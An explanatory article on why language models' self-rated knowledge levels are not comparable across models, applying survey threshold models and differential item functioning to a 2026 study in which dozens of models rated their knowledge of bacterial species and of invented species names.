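# Making language models' self-reports of knowledge comparable

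## Why the same answer can mean different things

Researchers who want to know how much a language model knows about a subject can test it with factual questions, or they can ask it, which takes less work. The model usually chooses from a few answers, such as limited, moderate or extensive. Suppose that two models are asked how much they know about the history of the Ottoman navy, and both answer "extensive". When they are then given the same hundred factual questions on that subject, one gets 85 right and the other gets 55. A reader who had seen only the word "extensive" would think the two models knew equally much about it.

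A *self-report of knowledge* is a model's own statement of how much it knows about a subject. The model's *measured knowledge* is the share of factual questions on the subject that it answers correctly. Limited, moderate and extensive are *ordered categories*, which means they have a rank order but no fixed distance between them. The person who writes the question can add a *rubric*, which is text that defines each category, and an *NA option*, which is an allowed answer meaning that the subject is unknown or does not exist.

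### The threshold model

Survey statisticians have a standard account of how a respondent chooses one of these categories. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes the respondent's actual level, the level the respondent perceives, and the category the respondent reports. The paper is about human respondents, but its account also applies to language models, with one addition.

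Let $\mu_i$ stand for what model $i$ actually knows about the subject, as a point on a continuous scale that nobody observes directly. The perceived level is

$$Y^*_i = \mu_i + b_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is random error, normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and $b_i$ is *self-perception bias*, a steady gap between what the model knows and what it takes itself to know. The model then reports category $k$ if its perceived level falls between two cut-off points:

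$$\tau_{i,k-1} < Y^*_i \le \tau_{i,k}$$

These cut-offs are the *thresholds*, the levels at which a respondent moves from one category to the next. With three categories, only two thresholds are finite, one between limited and moderate and one between moderate and extensive; the outermost two lie at minus and plus infinity. This model is a form of *ordered probit*, which uses thresholds to turn a hidden level plus normal error into ordered categories. The standard version gives all respondents the same thresholds, but here each respondent has its own, which is why $\tau$ has the subscript $i$.

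The term $b_i$ is an addition to King and colleagues' model. They leave it out because they assume that people perceive their own level correctly on average, with some noise. That assumption looks doubtful for language models, for reasons given below. "Perceived level" here means whatever quantity the model's answer depends on, and the equations don't require the model to introspect. The random error has a fairly concrete meaning for language models, because most of them generate text with some randomness. The same prompt can produce "moderate" on one run and "extensive" on the next.

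King and colleagues illustrate thresholds with age. A survey might offer only the answers child, young adult, middle-aged and elderly. "Elderly" might begin at 40 in a country with low life expectancy and a good deal later in a rich country. Two 50-year-olds, one from each country, could then give different answers even though both know exactly how old they are.

For the three-category question the model implies that the probability of the answer "extensive" is

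$$P(\text{extensive}) = \Phi(\mu_i + b_i - \tau_{i,2})$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Only the sum inside the brackets affects the answer, and quite different models can have the same sum. The figures below are invented, in units of the standard deviation of the random error.

| Model | Knowledge $\mu$ | Self-perception bias $b$ | Threshold for "extensive" $\tau_2$ | Chance of answering "extensive" |
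|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 69% |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 69% |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 | 69% |

Model A knows the most. Model B knows much less and overestimates its knowledge. Model C knows as little as B and estimates its knowledge correctly, but has a lower threshold for answering "extensive". Asking each model a thousand times would average out the random error and measure the 69% precisely, but it would still not distinguish the three. B and C are particularly hard to distinguish because raising a model's perceived level of knowledge by 0.8 everywhere has the same effect on its answers as lowering all its thresholds by 0.8.

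### Knowledge, misjudgement and thresholds

Two models' answers can differ, or agree when they shouldn't, for three reasons: the models know different amounts, they misjudge what they know, or they set their thresholds in different places. The researcher is asking only about the difference in knowledge. A well-known account of how people answer survey questions helps show where the other two arise. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) summarises the account in four steps: a respondent understands the question, retrieves relevant information, forms a judgement and maps that judgement onto the scale. Misjudgement arises during retrieval and judgement, while thresholds affect the mapping. Whether anything inside a language model corresponds to these steps is an open question, but the distinction is useful because the two kinds of error need different remedies.

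*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) provides fairly direct evidence that models misjudge what they know. In one test, models chose which of two named entities they recognised better. This comparison has no categories and therefore no thresholds, so any error must arise before thresholds would apply. Each model's ranking of the names followed how widely known a name was across the whole panel of models (a rank correlation of about 0.6), but had almost no relation to the model's own record on the entities it demonstrably knew (about 0). The rankings from three vendors' models also agreed with one another at about 0.90, more closely than any of them agreed with measured recognition. The models seem to have reported how famous a name was rather than how well they recognised it. The near-zero correlation needs some caution, because restricting the comparison to entities a model knows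 leaves less variation to track, and the models almost never preferred a fictional name to one they really knew.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports similar results for a broader set of traits, including capability, sycophancy and reward hacking. Models' answers to abstract questions about themselves had an average correlation of 0.04 with their measured behaviour. The average of *other* models' self-reports correlated slightly better, at 0.10. Most of these traits don't concern knowledge of a subject. Where the answers were ratings, differing thresholds may explain part of the mismatch.

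The results on fame also suggest that a single number $b_i$ is too simple. A model that judges its knowledge by a subject's fame will overrate itself on famous subjects it knows little about and underrate itself on obscure ones its training covered well. Its error varies with the subject, so subtracting a constant will not remove it.

The evidence for thresholds is less direct. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) collected 74.9 million ratings from 10 models with openly available weights, which rated more than 100,000 words on properties such as concreteness, emotional arousal and morality. They then statistically split each rating into a part that all models share for that word, a constant offset for the model, a part specific to that model and word, and noise. The offsets would be negligible if models used the scales alike, but they were substantial for morality. For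 several other properties, including concreteness, the shared part dominated. The part specific to model and word made up 16.9% of the variance on average, so correcting each model by its own constant would still leave considerable differences between models.

The study shows that models can differ in how high they generally rate the same words on the same scale. This doesn't necessarily mean that their thresholds differ, because a model that gives high morality ratings throughout might have a low threshold for the upper numbers or might evaluate words more favourably. Since these are ratings of words, we also can't infer from them how far apart models' thresholds for "extensive knowledge" are.

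Researchers who use language models to judge texts already build such differences into their statistics. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) models the log-odds that a rater gives a summary the next higher score as the summary's quality minus the rater's severity, a term for the dimension under evaluation, and a threshold for that step of the scale. *Rating the Raters* (2026) treats hate speech labels similarly. A more severe rater has higher thresholds for "hatefulness" and applies the label less often. In both papers, severity is a single number that moves all of a rater's thresholds together, whereas the thresholds $\tau_{i,k}$ above can also move separately, so one language model might have a narrow "moderate" and another a wide one.

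The judges' method can't be applied directly to self-reports because it depends on judges rating the same things. A summary has one quality, whoever scores it, so a systematic gap between two judges' scores must come from the judges. In a self-report, each model rates only itself, so a gap between two models' ratings could come from their knowledge, their severity, or both. Separating knowledge from severity statistically requires either an outside measurement of what the models know or a common object that all of them rate.

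### Two senses of differential item functioning

The technical name for the threshold problem is *differential item functioning*, or DIF. In general, it means that respondents at the same true level answer the same question differently because of who they are. The term comes from educational testing, where answers are right or wrong, and its different meaning there can cause confusion when it is applied to self-reports.

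Testing specialists originally spoke of "item bias", an item being a single test question. Zumbo (2007), in *Three Generations of DIF Analyses*, recounts how they adopted the more neutral term in a highly politicised debate about the fairness of tests to women and to racial minorities. A plain gap in results between two groups does not count as DIF, since the groups may differ in what they know. As Zieky (2003), in *A DIF Primer*, explains for the Educational Testing Service, an American test publisher, DIF occurs when people of about equal knowledge and skill in different groups perform in substantially different ways on a question. Analysts usually match people on their total test score and then look for a remaining difference on the single item. One common method fits the regression

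$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{correct}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s + \beta_2 g + \beta_3 (s \times g)$$

where $s$ is the total score and $g$ marks the group. If $\beta_2$ differs from zero and $\beta_3$ does not, the item favours one group to the same degree at every level of ability, and the DIF is *uniform*. If $\beta_3$ differs from zero, the advantage changes with ability and may even reverse, and the DIF is *non-uniform*.

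A question can show DIF and still be fair. Zieky gives the example of a question about breast cancer in a licensing test for nurses. Women may find it easier than equally able men do, but the question is fair if every nurse ought to know the answer.

This original sense applies to language models whenever they take tests, as in two studies that use an answer key. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) treats models as respondents and benchmark questions as items. It extends a standard statistical model of overall ability and item easiness with a term for the distance between each language model and each question, which can capture unexpected failures and successes. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) looks for questions that behave differently in one language than in another, independently of overall difficulty. It puts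 the languages on a common scale by using as anchors the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking varies least across languages.

Self-reports have no answer key that marks "moderate" as correct for a given model on a given subject, so nobody can score the answers or match respondents by their scores. Respondents differ instead in where they begin and end each category. The testing and survey senses of DIF are still formally connected. For items with ordered answers, *Scale length does matter* defines uniform DIF as a difference between groups in the thresholds, and non-uniform DIF as a difference in how strongly the answer follows the hidden level. However, King and colleagues remark that their remedy for DIF in surveys seems to suit every field with the problem except educational testing, where the term arose.

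Health surveys show how large the effect can be among people. *True health vs. response styles* (Jürges, 2006) used a survey of about 22,000 people aged 50 and over in ten European countries. In it, 19.8% of Danes and 4.6% of Germans called their health "excellent", yet Denmark had the lowest life expectancy of the ten countries. Jürges built an index of health from diagnosed conditions, grip strength, walking speed and body mass. Among people with a perfect score, 46.7% of Danes and 17.1% of Germans said "excellent". When he applied the same average thresholds to everyone, the figures for all Danes and Germans became 9.2% and 9.5%. Part of the explanation may be that Germans would often hear *ausgezeichnet*, the translation of "excellent", as ironic exaggeration when it refers to health.

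The adjustment assumes that a given illness reduces health equally in every country, and Jürges found signs that this is not quite true. A further problem, which matters more for language models, is that an outside measure of health can reveal a gap between people's health and their answers but not its cause. The Danes may set a low threshold for "excellent", or they may believe they are healthier than they are. A factual test would likewise reveal a gap between what models B and C above know and what they report, without distinguishing between the two models.

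### Who uses self-reports, and what comparison requires

People use models' self-reports to filter a model's output, choose a model for a job and rank models against each other. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* (Münch, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) uses them for all three purposes in a study of bacteria, and raises the possibility that some models "use different internal thresholds". A related practice uses a model's confidence about a single question. In *Confidence-Driven Multi-Scale Model Selection for Cost-Efficient Inference* (2026), a small model's estimate of whether it knows the answer helps decide whether a larger, more expensive model should take over. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) examines the same kind of hand-over in several languages. It cites earlier findings that confidence is less reliable outside English and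 that models' ability to recognise the limits of their knowledge does not transfer reliably between tasks.

These uses have different requirements. Filtering one model's output only requires that the model be right more often on subjects where it reports more knowledge. Its thresholds can be unusual as long as they don't change, because the user can check the model's accuracy in each category and choose a cut-off accordingly. Choosing between models, or ranking them, requires each category to stand for the same level of knowledge in all of them. Using a single filter for several models has the same requirement, because a rule that keeps only what models report under "extensive" will admit weaker material from a model with a low threshold for that category.

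Making self-reports comparable starts with many models' answers to the same question, which the bacteria study provides. The next step is to look at the question's wording, including the labels, the rubric and the NA option, since clearer wording may prevent some of the differences. The answers then need to be tested against measured knowledge. Where thresholds still differ, survey research offers *anchoring vignettes*, short descriptions of fictional respondents that each real respondent rates on the same scale as itself. Vignettes give all respondents the same thing to rate, which self-reports do not. The method assumes *response consistency*, meaning that a respondent uses the same thresholds for itself and for the vignettes, and *vignette equivalence*, meaning that all respondents understand a vignette as describing the same level. Because a vignette describes somebody else, it can reveal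 a model's thresholds but not its self-perception bias.

Researchers have tried the vignette method on people in many countries, but no published study appears to have applied it to language models' self-reports of knowledge. Writing vignettes for models and then checking whether an adjustment based on them can be trusted are still only proposals. Scoring and ranking the models comes last because it depends on the results of the earlier tasks.

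## What 57 models said they knew about bacteria

Microbiologists want to know each bacterial species' traits, such as its shape, whether it moves and whether it causes disease. This information is scattered across research papers, handbooks and databases, and collecting it by hand is slow. Developers train language models on much of the same literature, so a model might be able to supply a missing trait from the species' name alone. But it will also supply traits for a species it has no information about. In their bacteria study, which *Genome Biology* published in July 2026, Münch and colleagues therefore asked models to rate their knowledge of each species, hoping the ratings would show which of the models' other answers to trust.

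### The models, the species and the question

The study had 57 models rate invented species names to test whether they would report not recognising a name. Of these models, 31 assigned traits to real species and 22 rated real species. The researchers limited the latter group to 22 to keep costs manageable while still covering a variety of models. The 57 range from small models that run on a local computer to large commercial ones such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

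All of these models came out between 2023 and 2025. The results can show how widely language models differ in their self-reports, but not how the models of late 2026 would answer. Münch and colleagues expect their rankings of individual models to become outdated quickly and consider their testing framework the longer-lasting contribution.

The databases have fairly complete trait records for the 3,884 species that the 22 models rated, so the ratings discussed here come mostly from better-studied bacteria. A separate list of 15,256 species has much sparser records. Each model received only a species' name, with no examples and no access to a search engine or database. The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's word choice, to zero. Repeated runs should then produce nearly the same answer, so chance variation between runs can explain little of the disagreement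 between models.

The possible answers were limited, moderate, extensive and NA. The rubric defined the first three largely by how much research exists on a species, which is not quite the same as how much a model knows about it. If a model used a near-synonym such as "minimal" or "high", the researchers' software converted it to the matching category.

These ratings can't be checked against correct answers. Münch and colleagues argue that the right category for a given model depends on its training data, which most developers keep private. They looked instead at how far the models agreed with one another, and at whether the ratings followed the number of Google results for each species. Agreement is an imperfect substitute for correctness, because all 22 models could overrate their knowledge of a famous species, and two models trained on different texts could rate an obscure species differently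 and both be right.

### How far the models disagreed

The models rarely gave a unanimous answer.

| Number of different answers for a species | Species | Share of all species |
|---|---|---|
| One (all models agree) | 91 | 2.3% |
| Two | 1,046 | 26.9% |
| Three | 2,291 | 59.0% |
| Four | 456 | 11.7% |

These counts make the disagreement look somewhat worse than it is, because a single dissenting model is enough to break a consensus. Suppose that each of 22 models independently gave the most common answer 84% of the time. They would then all agree on only about 2% of species, which is roughly what happened. The researchers also used a finer measure, the Shannon entropy of the answers,

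$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of models that gave answer $k$. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 0 when all models agree and 2 when they divide evenly between the four answers. If 21 models agree and one dissents, it is about 0.27, so a lone outlier counts for little.

The unanimous ratings are much as a microbiologist would expect. Every model chose "extensive" for *Escherichia coli* and *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, and "limited" for *Chryseobacterium endophyticum*, which researchers first described in 2017. Münch and colleagues take this as validating the rating system. The agreement suggests that the ratings reflect something real, but it is weak evidence that the models share thresholds. *E. coli* is so well known that it probably lies above every model's threshold for "extensive", even if those thresholds differ. Differences in thresholds would mostly affect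 the ratings of moderately well-known species.

Some of the strongest disagreement seems to come from the species' names. Taxonomists recently reclassified *Metamycoplasma arthritidis*, for example, so a model may know the organism but not recognize its current name. Other cases involve variant Latin spellings, or a prefix such as "pseudo-" that may lead a model to associate one species with another. These models differ at the first step in the four-step account of survey answers, in what they understand the question to be about. Moving all of a model's thresholds up or down would not correct such errors.

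### Explaining 1,391 against 111

The sharpest contrast Münch and colleagues report is between two OpenAI models. Gpt-4o-mini chose "extensive" for 1,391 species (35.8% of the total), while gpt-4 chose it for 111 (2.9%). The researchers suggest that smaller models trained to follow instructions may overestimate their familiarity with organisms or apply different thresholds. The threshold model from the previous section shows why it is hard to choose between these explanations.

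Assume that the knowledge a model perceives itself to have varies across species along a normal curve, with mean $m_i$ and standard deviation $s_i$ for model $i$. The share of species it rates "extensive" is then

$$P_i(\text{extensive}) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\tau_i - m_i}{s_i}\right)$$

where $\tau_i$ is its threshold for that category. The observed share determines only the value of the fraction, which is about 0.36 for gpt-4o-mini and 1.90 for gpt-4.

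If gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4 have the same mean and spread of perceived knowledge, their thresholds must differ. Gpt-4o-mini's is 0.36 standard deviations above the average species and gpt-4's is 1.90 above it. If they have the same threshold and spread, their means must differ by 1.54 standard deviations. Gpt-4o-mini's higher mean could then reflect more actual knowledge or only more perceived knowledge.

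The table shows all three possibilities. Knowledge is measured in units of its spread across species, with gpt-4's average set to zero. For simplicity, the table assumes that each model perceives its knowledge without random error. Each row predicts exactly 1,391 and 111 "extensive" ratings. The last column gives a model's average actual knowledge of the species it rates "extensive".

| Explanation | Model | Mean actual knowledge | Self-perception bias | Threshold | Average knowledge within "extensive" |
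|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different thresholds | gpt-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 1.04 |
| | gpt-4 | 0 | 0 | 1.90 | 2.29 |
| Different knowledge | gpt-4o-mini | 1.54 | 0 | 1.90 | 2.58 |
| | gpt-4 | 0 | 0 | 1.90 | 2.29 |
| Overestimation | gpt-4o-mini | 0 | 1.54 | 1.90 | 1.04 |
| | gpt-4 | 0 | 0 | 1.90 | 2.29 |

The normal curve is a simplification chosen for convenience. The real distribution is probably lopsided, because researchers have studied a few bacteria intensively and most of them hardly at all. A different curve would change the numbers, but higher perceived knowledge would still have the same effect as lower thresholds, so the ambiguity would remain. The two models could also differ in how much their perceived knowledge varies across species. With the same mean and threshold as gpt-4, gpt-4o-mini would produce these counts if its perceived knowledge varied about five times as much.

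The gap between gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4 probably comes mainly from overestimation, different thresholds or a mixture of the two, as the researchers suggest. It would be surprising if gpt-4o-mini, the smaller model, knew far more about bacteria than gpt-4. Among the 15 models in the study with reported sizes, larger ones tended to assign traits more accurately (a correlation of 0.74).

They also found that gpt-4 answered NA for about twice as many species as most other models did. If NA is treated as the lowest category, gpt-4 was more cautious at both ends of the scale, as it would be if all its thresholds were higher or if it perceived itself as knowing less about everything.

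Accuracy within the "extensive" category would help test whether gpt-4o-mini simply knows more. If it does, it should be slightly more accurate than gpt-4 on the species it rates "extensive". If it overestimates its knowledge or has a low threshold for "extensive", it should be clearly less accurate. The article's text reports a mean accuracy of 82% within "extensive" for the models that the researchers used to fill gaps in the databases, but gives no separate figures for gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4. The researchers have published their database of answers, so anyone could make the comparison for models that both rated the species and assigned traits to them. The comparison would not distinguish overestimation from a low threshold, because both predict the same accuracy.

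A simpler check, using the published ratings, is whether gpt-4's 111 "extensive" species are all among gpt-4o-mini's 1,391. They would be if the two models ranked all the species in the same order, whichever explanation is right. Many exceptions would mean that the models also rank the species differently, which no single shift in thresholds or knowledge could explain.

### Accuracy in each category

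The ratings have no answer key, but the database records serve as one for the traits. The researchers had the models choose a value for each of ten traits, this time without an NA option, and scored the choices by *balanced accuracy*, which is the share of correct answers for each possible value of a trait, averaged across those values. A model that calls every species motile gets all the motile species right and all the others wrong, so it scores 50% however common motility is.

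They then matched each trait answer with the rating the same model had given that species. To avoid very small samples, they used only combinations of a model and a trait with at least 30 species of known trait value in each category. They excluded NA answers. Average balanced accuracy was 72.6% for species rated "limited", 76.2% for "moderate" and 79.7% for "extensive". A statistical test for a rising trend across ordered groups gave a p-value of about 0.00000025, and the relationship was positive for eight of the nine traits with enough data.

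The ratings are therefore informative about accuracy, though the top and bottom categories differ by only about seven percentage points. Models still do fairly well on species for which they report limited knowledge, perhaps because related bacteria share many traits and a model can guess from the genus, the first part of the name. The rating also covers a whole species, while the score concerns particular traits. The researchers' online prompt collection, MicrobeLLM, includes further questions about a model's knowledge of each trait, which they wrote to check whether the overall rating approximates the specific ones.

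A rising average across many models does not show that "extensive" means the same thing in each. The first row below gives the study's averages. The other rows are invented and show two ways a pair of models could produce those averages.

| | Limited | Moderate | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average in the study | 72.6% | 76.2% | 79.7% |
| Pair with matching categories: both models | 72.6% | 76.2% | 79.7% |
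| Pair with different categories: weaker model | 64.6% | 68.2% | 71.7% |
| Pair with different categories: stronger model | 80.6% | 84.2% | 87.7% |

Both pairs have the same averages, and accuracy rises with reported knowledge in every model. But in the pair with different categories, the stronger model is more accurate where it reports "limited" knowledge than the weaker model is where it reports "extensive" knowledge. Someone who chose between those two models by their self-reports would often choose the wrong one.

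Pooling can also produce a trend that no single model shows. If better models answered "extensive" more often, the "extensive" group would contain more of their answers and score higher, even if no model's ratings separated the species it knew from those it didn't. Münch and colleagues report that the rise was consistent across models, with occasional exceptions, so pooling is unlikely to explain all of it.

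The mix of species in each category also matters. When the researchers restricted the trait assignments to species rated "extensive", accuracy changed by very different amounts depending on the trait. It rose most for Gram staining, a laboratory test that classifies bacteria by their cell walls, from 69.5% to 98.1%. For plant pathogenicity, whether a species causes disease in plants, it rose from 79.4% to 90.9%. It hardly changed for motility and fell by 7 points for tolerance of extreme environments.

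Some or even most of that gain may not reflect better knowledge. A species can be Gram-positive, Gram-negative or Gram-variable, and the models did poorly mainly on the variable ones. A model that is right about 98% of positive species, 98% of negative species and 12% of variable species has a balanced accuracy of 69%. If none of the species it rates "extensive" were variable, it would score about 98% on them, even if it knew them no better than the rest.

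The researchers mostly avoided the problem of comparing models when they used the ratings themselves. They had one model, grok-3-mini, fill gaps in the trait data for the species with sparse records, and kept only its answers about species for which it had reported "extensive" knowledge. This gave 1,382 new entries for 253 species. They checked a sample of new entries against the literature. Of the 26 "extensive" entries with a clear result, 21 (81%) were correct.

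For the better-documented species, the researchers used whichever model did best on each trait, which added 295 entries. These "extensive" answers came from several models, so differences in the models' thresholds could have mattered. However, the researchers did not have to assume that the word meant the same in each model, because they had compared the models' measured accuracy within that category before choosing among them.

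## Writing the question: labels, definitions, examples and the NA option

Münch and colleagues wrote three versions of the rating question for their bacteria study, which they call Templates 1, 2 and 3. They used Template 3 for the ratings of real species discussed above. The full texts are in their MicrobeLLM collection.

| | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the instructions | 391 characters | 1,628 characters | 2,149 characters |
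| Meaning of "limited" | Minimal to basic information available | The same, described at length | Fewer than 10 articles, 5 strains and 2 subspecies; no complete genome |
| Meaning of "extensive" | A wealth of information available | The same, described at length | More than 50 articles, 10 strains and 4 subspecies; several complete genomes |
| Example species | None | None | Two or three per category |
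| NA option | No | Yes | Yes |

### What is asked

The question in all three templates is how much information about a species exists. Template 2 refers to "available scientific literature" and Template 3 to "available data and research". On the project's website for *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues instead describe the answers in terms of what the model itself knows, explaining "limited" as "I know only basic facts or context."

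The amount of published research on a species doesn't depend on which model is rating it, so models that answered the literal question perfectly would all give the same ratings, however much their knowledge differed. Models already seem inclined to report how famous something is when asked whether they recognise it, and this wording encourages this.

The comparison with Google results has the same problem. The rank correlation between a model's ratings and the number of search results was 0.70 for gpt-4 and 0.36 for gpt-4o-mini. This correlation is a reasonable test of the question as written, and it suggests that gpt-4 is better at judging how prominent a species is, but it doesn't show that gpt-4 is better at judging its own knowledge.

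MicrobeLLM also contains 13 trait-specific prompts, which come closer to a self-report. In the prompt on oxygen requirements, for example, the model has to determine "your level of scientific knowledge" about that trait. "Limited" means that the model can confidently state the trait only by inferring it from the genus. The definition of "extensive", however, is again about the literature and requires consistent coverage in several independent publications.

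Münch and colleagues wrote these prompts in response to a reviewer. They planned to give a model Template 3 and all 13 prompts for the same sample of species, summarize the 13 ratings as a mean, maximum or most common answer, and correlate the result with the overall rating. The article's main text reports no results from this comparison. A high correlation would support using one overall question instead of 13, but a model that overrated its knowledge of every trait could also produce one.

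Asking a model about its own ability to answer would avoid the confusion with fame, and there is some evidence that such questions are informative. In *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026), 12 models attempted 38 tasks and then rated themselves from 1 to 10 on seven dimensions, including effort, ability and confidence. Effort ratings best predicted failure on tasks that needed reasoning, while ability and confidence ratings were better predictors on tasks that mainly needed recall, as factual questions do. However, the models rated tasks they had just attempted, whereas a self-report of knowledge usually comes before any factual question.

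### How many categories

More categories can record finer differences only if models use them. Dai and Wang (2026) tested this in *Beyond 0–100* by having six models answer questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and rate their confidence in each answer on numerical scales. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 numbers, and its three most common ratings made up between 78% and 92% of the total.

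Dai and Wang then varied the length of the scale, adding a seventh model for this part. They measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with a statistic called meta-d′, which they define as

$$\text{meta-}d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of correct answers that received high confidence and $F$ is the share of wrong answers that did. If confidence carries no information, $H$ equals $F$ and the result is zero. Averaged over the seven models, meta-d′ was 1.34 on a scale from 0 to 5, 1.59 on 0 to 20 and 1.51 on 0 to 100. Every model did worst on 0 to 5 and best on 0 to 20.

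This counts against very short scales, though perhaps less than it first appears. Dai and Wang counted confidence as high if it was above a cut-off of either 90% or 95% of the scale's range. On the scale from 0 to 5, only the answer 5 passes either cut-off, so their scoring treats 3 and 4 alike. Confidence in a single answer also differs from knowledge of a whole subject.

Each category added to a self-report scale also adds a threshold, which researchers must estimate separately for every model. They can instead keep the scale short and ask each question repeatedly. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used five labelled points and put each item to each model 30 times, with some randomness in the output. For the seven models whose answer probabilities were available, the average of the 30 runs matched the exact expected score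 almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.999). If one model answers "extensive" in 20 of 30 runs and another does so in all 30, the difference in their answers is visible even with three categories.

### Which words

Models can differ in how they use numbers, as well as words like "extensive". In Dai and Wang's study, GPT-5.2 most often stated a confidence of 95 and was right 85% of the time when it did. Gemini 3.1 Pro most often stated 100 and was right 79% of the time when it did. Someone who compared the two numbers directly would trust Gemini's answers more, although they were right less often.

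A model can give much the same ratings with verbal labels as with numbers. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had four models repeat some of their tasks using ten phrases, from "not at all" to "completely", instead of the numbers 1 to 10. The intraclass correlation between the two sets of ratings, which is 1 when they are identical, ranged from 0.86 to 0.95 for ability and from 0.78 to 0.95 for confidence. The prompt listed the phrases in order, so a model could have treated them as ten numbered steps. The correlations also compare each model's ratings only with its own, not with other models'.

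Other changes of wording have a measurable effect. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared seven versions of a confidence question, which varied the number range, the key term ("probability", "certainty" or "confidence") and the use of verbal answers. Its stability measure was 0.913 across these versions and 0.986 when other parts of the prompt changed. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that phrases such as "I am not very sure" can't be compared until they are converted to a common scale, and that they may reflect a learned style of communication rather than what the model knows.

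The most direct evidence on how models read such words comes from *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026), which asked 19 models to turn 11 expressions of probability into numbers from 0 to 100, ten times each. On average the models ranked the words in the same order as people do, but gave most of them somewhat higher numbers. They disagreed most about "possible", which averaged about 51, compared with about 37 in older studies of people. They hardly disagreed about "even chance", which also lies near the middle of the scale but has a fixed meaning.

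"Moderate" is probably less precise than "even chance" and closer to "possible". This is only an analogy, because nobody appears to have measured how much knowledge models take "limited", "moderate" and "extensive" to mean. But it suggests that the middle category needs a definition at least as much as the outer two.

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model used words consistently. Each model chose a word for a given number, then turned that word back into a number in a separate query. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by 4.5 points on average and Llama 3 8B by 27.7. A model that always answered 50 would miss by about 25, and four of the 19 models did worse than that. For such models, better labels may not help much.

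### Definitions and examples

Template 3 replaces vague descriptions with counts, which should in principle give all models the same thresholds. But a species can meet criteria from more than one category, such as by having 200 articles but no subspecies, and the template doesn't specify which criterion determines the answer.

The counts also seem to conflict with the examples. Template 3 names *Pseudomonas putida* and *Lactobacillus plantarum* as "moderate" species, which it defines as having 10 to 50 articles. *P. putida* is widely used in biotechnology, and *L. plantarum* in fermented foods and probiotics. Each has well over 50 articles, probably thousands, so both should be "extensive" by the counts. A model that follows the examples will set a much higher threshold for "extensive" than one that follows the counts. The rubric could therefore create the differences between models that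 it was meant to prevent.

Examples can also give away answers. All 22 models rated *Escherichia coli* "extensive", and Template 3 uses it as an example of that category. The species that Münch and colleagues mention as rated "limited" by every model all belong to the genus *Chryseobacterium*, as does one of the template's two examples of "limited". The models may have agreed as much because of the prompt as because of their knowledge. Researchers who give examples should leave those subjects, and probably their close relatives, out of the analysis.

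Example species also pose a problem because models can differ in how well they know a species, even though the amount of literature on it is the same. If one model knows *P. putida* well and another does not, naming it as an example of "moderate" knowledge would define that category differently for each. An anchoring vignette avoids this by describing what a fictional respondent knows.

Some evidence suggests that concrete definitions work better than formal ones, but it comes from a different task. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* matched survey comments to descriptions of the five points on a scale. It used an embedding model, which represents texts as lists of numbers so that similar texts lie close together. The model found the expected rating for 9 of 17 comments when the descriptions were formal, such as "I am very dissatisfied", and for 14 when they were concrete,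 such as descriptions of being frustrated or finding everything easy.

The author attributes this to the formal descriptions being too similar for the embedding model to tell apart. Language models may have less trouble with this. On a later set of 69 comments, the embedding method matched about two thirds of the expected ratings even with concrete descriptions, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o, which rated the comments directly, matched 87% and 83%. For a self-report, concrete definitions are preferable mainly because researchers can check them.

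### The NA option and invented names

Münch and colleagues tested the effect of wording with 200 invented species names. They report the error rate, which is how often models placed these names in one of the three knowledge categories. The models include Llama-3-8b-instruct, a small model from Meta, and larger ones such as gpt-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

| | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
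| Llama-3-8b-instruct | 98% | 97.5% | 74% |
| Larger models | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0% |

The figures for Template 1 are hard to interpret. The article counts limited, moderate and extensive as errors and NA as correct, and it records unreadable answers separately. Template 1 offers only the three answers that count as errors, so a model that followed its instructions would be wrong about every name. The larger models had an error rate of 1.5%, so they must have given some other response to about 197 of the 200 names.

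They may well have done so, since a capable model might answer NA or refuse even though the prompt offers no such choice. But MicrobeLLM's notes on Template 1 treat NA as a sign of a poor response, and its published format accepts only the three categories. Alternatively, the researchers may have counted "limited" as correct for this template, though the article's rule makes no such exception. Either way, the error rates for Template 1 reflect both whether a model recognizes invented names and whether it is willing to depart from the format, so they shouldn't be compared directly with those for the other templates.

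Templates 2 and 3 are easier to compare because both offer NA. Llama-3-8b-instruct gave a knowledge category to 195 names under Template 2 and 148 under Template 3. The larger models did so for one name under Template 2 and none under Template 3. The gap between the small model and the larger ones fell from 97 percentage points to 74. The effect of changing the rubric therefore depends on the model, which is called an interaction between model and rubric.

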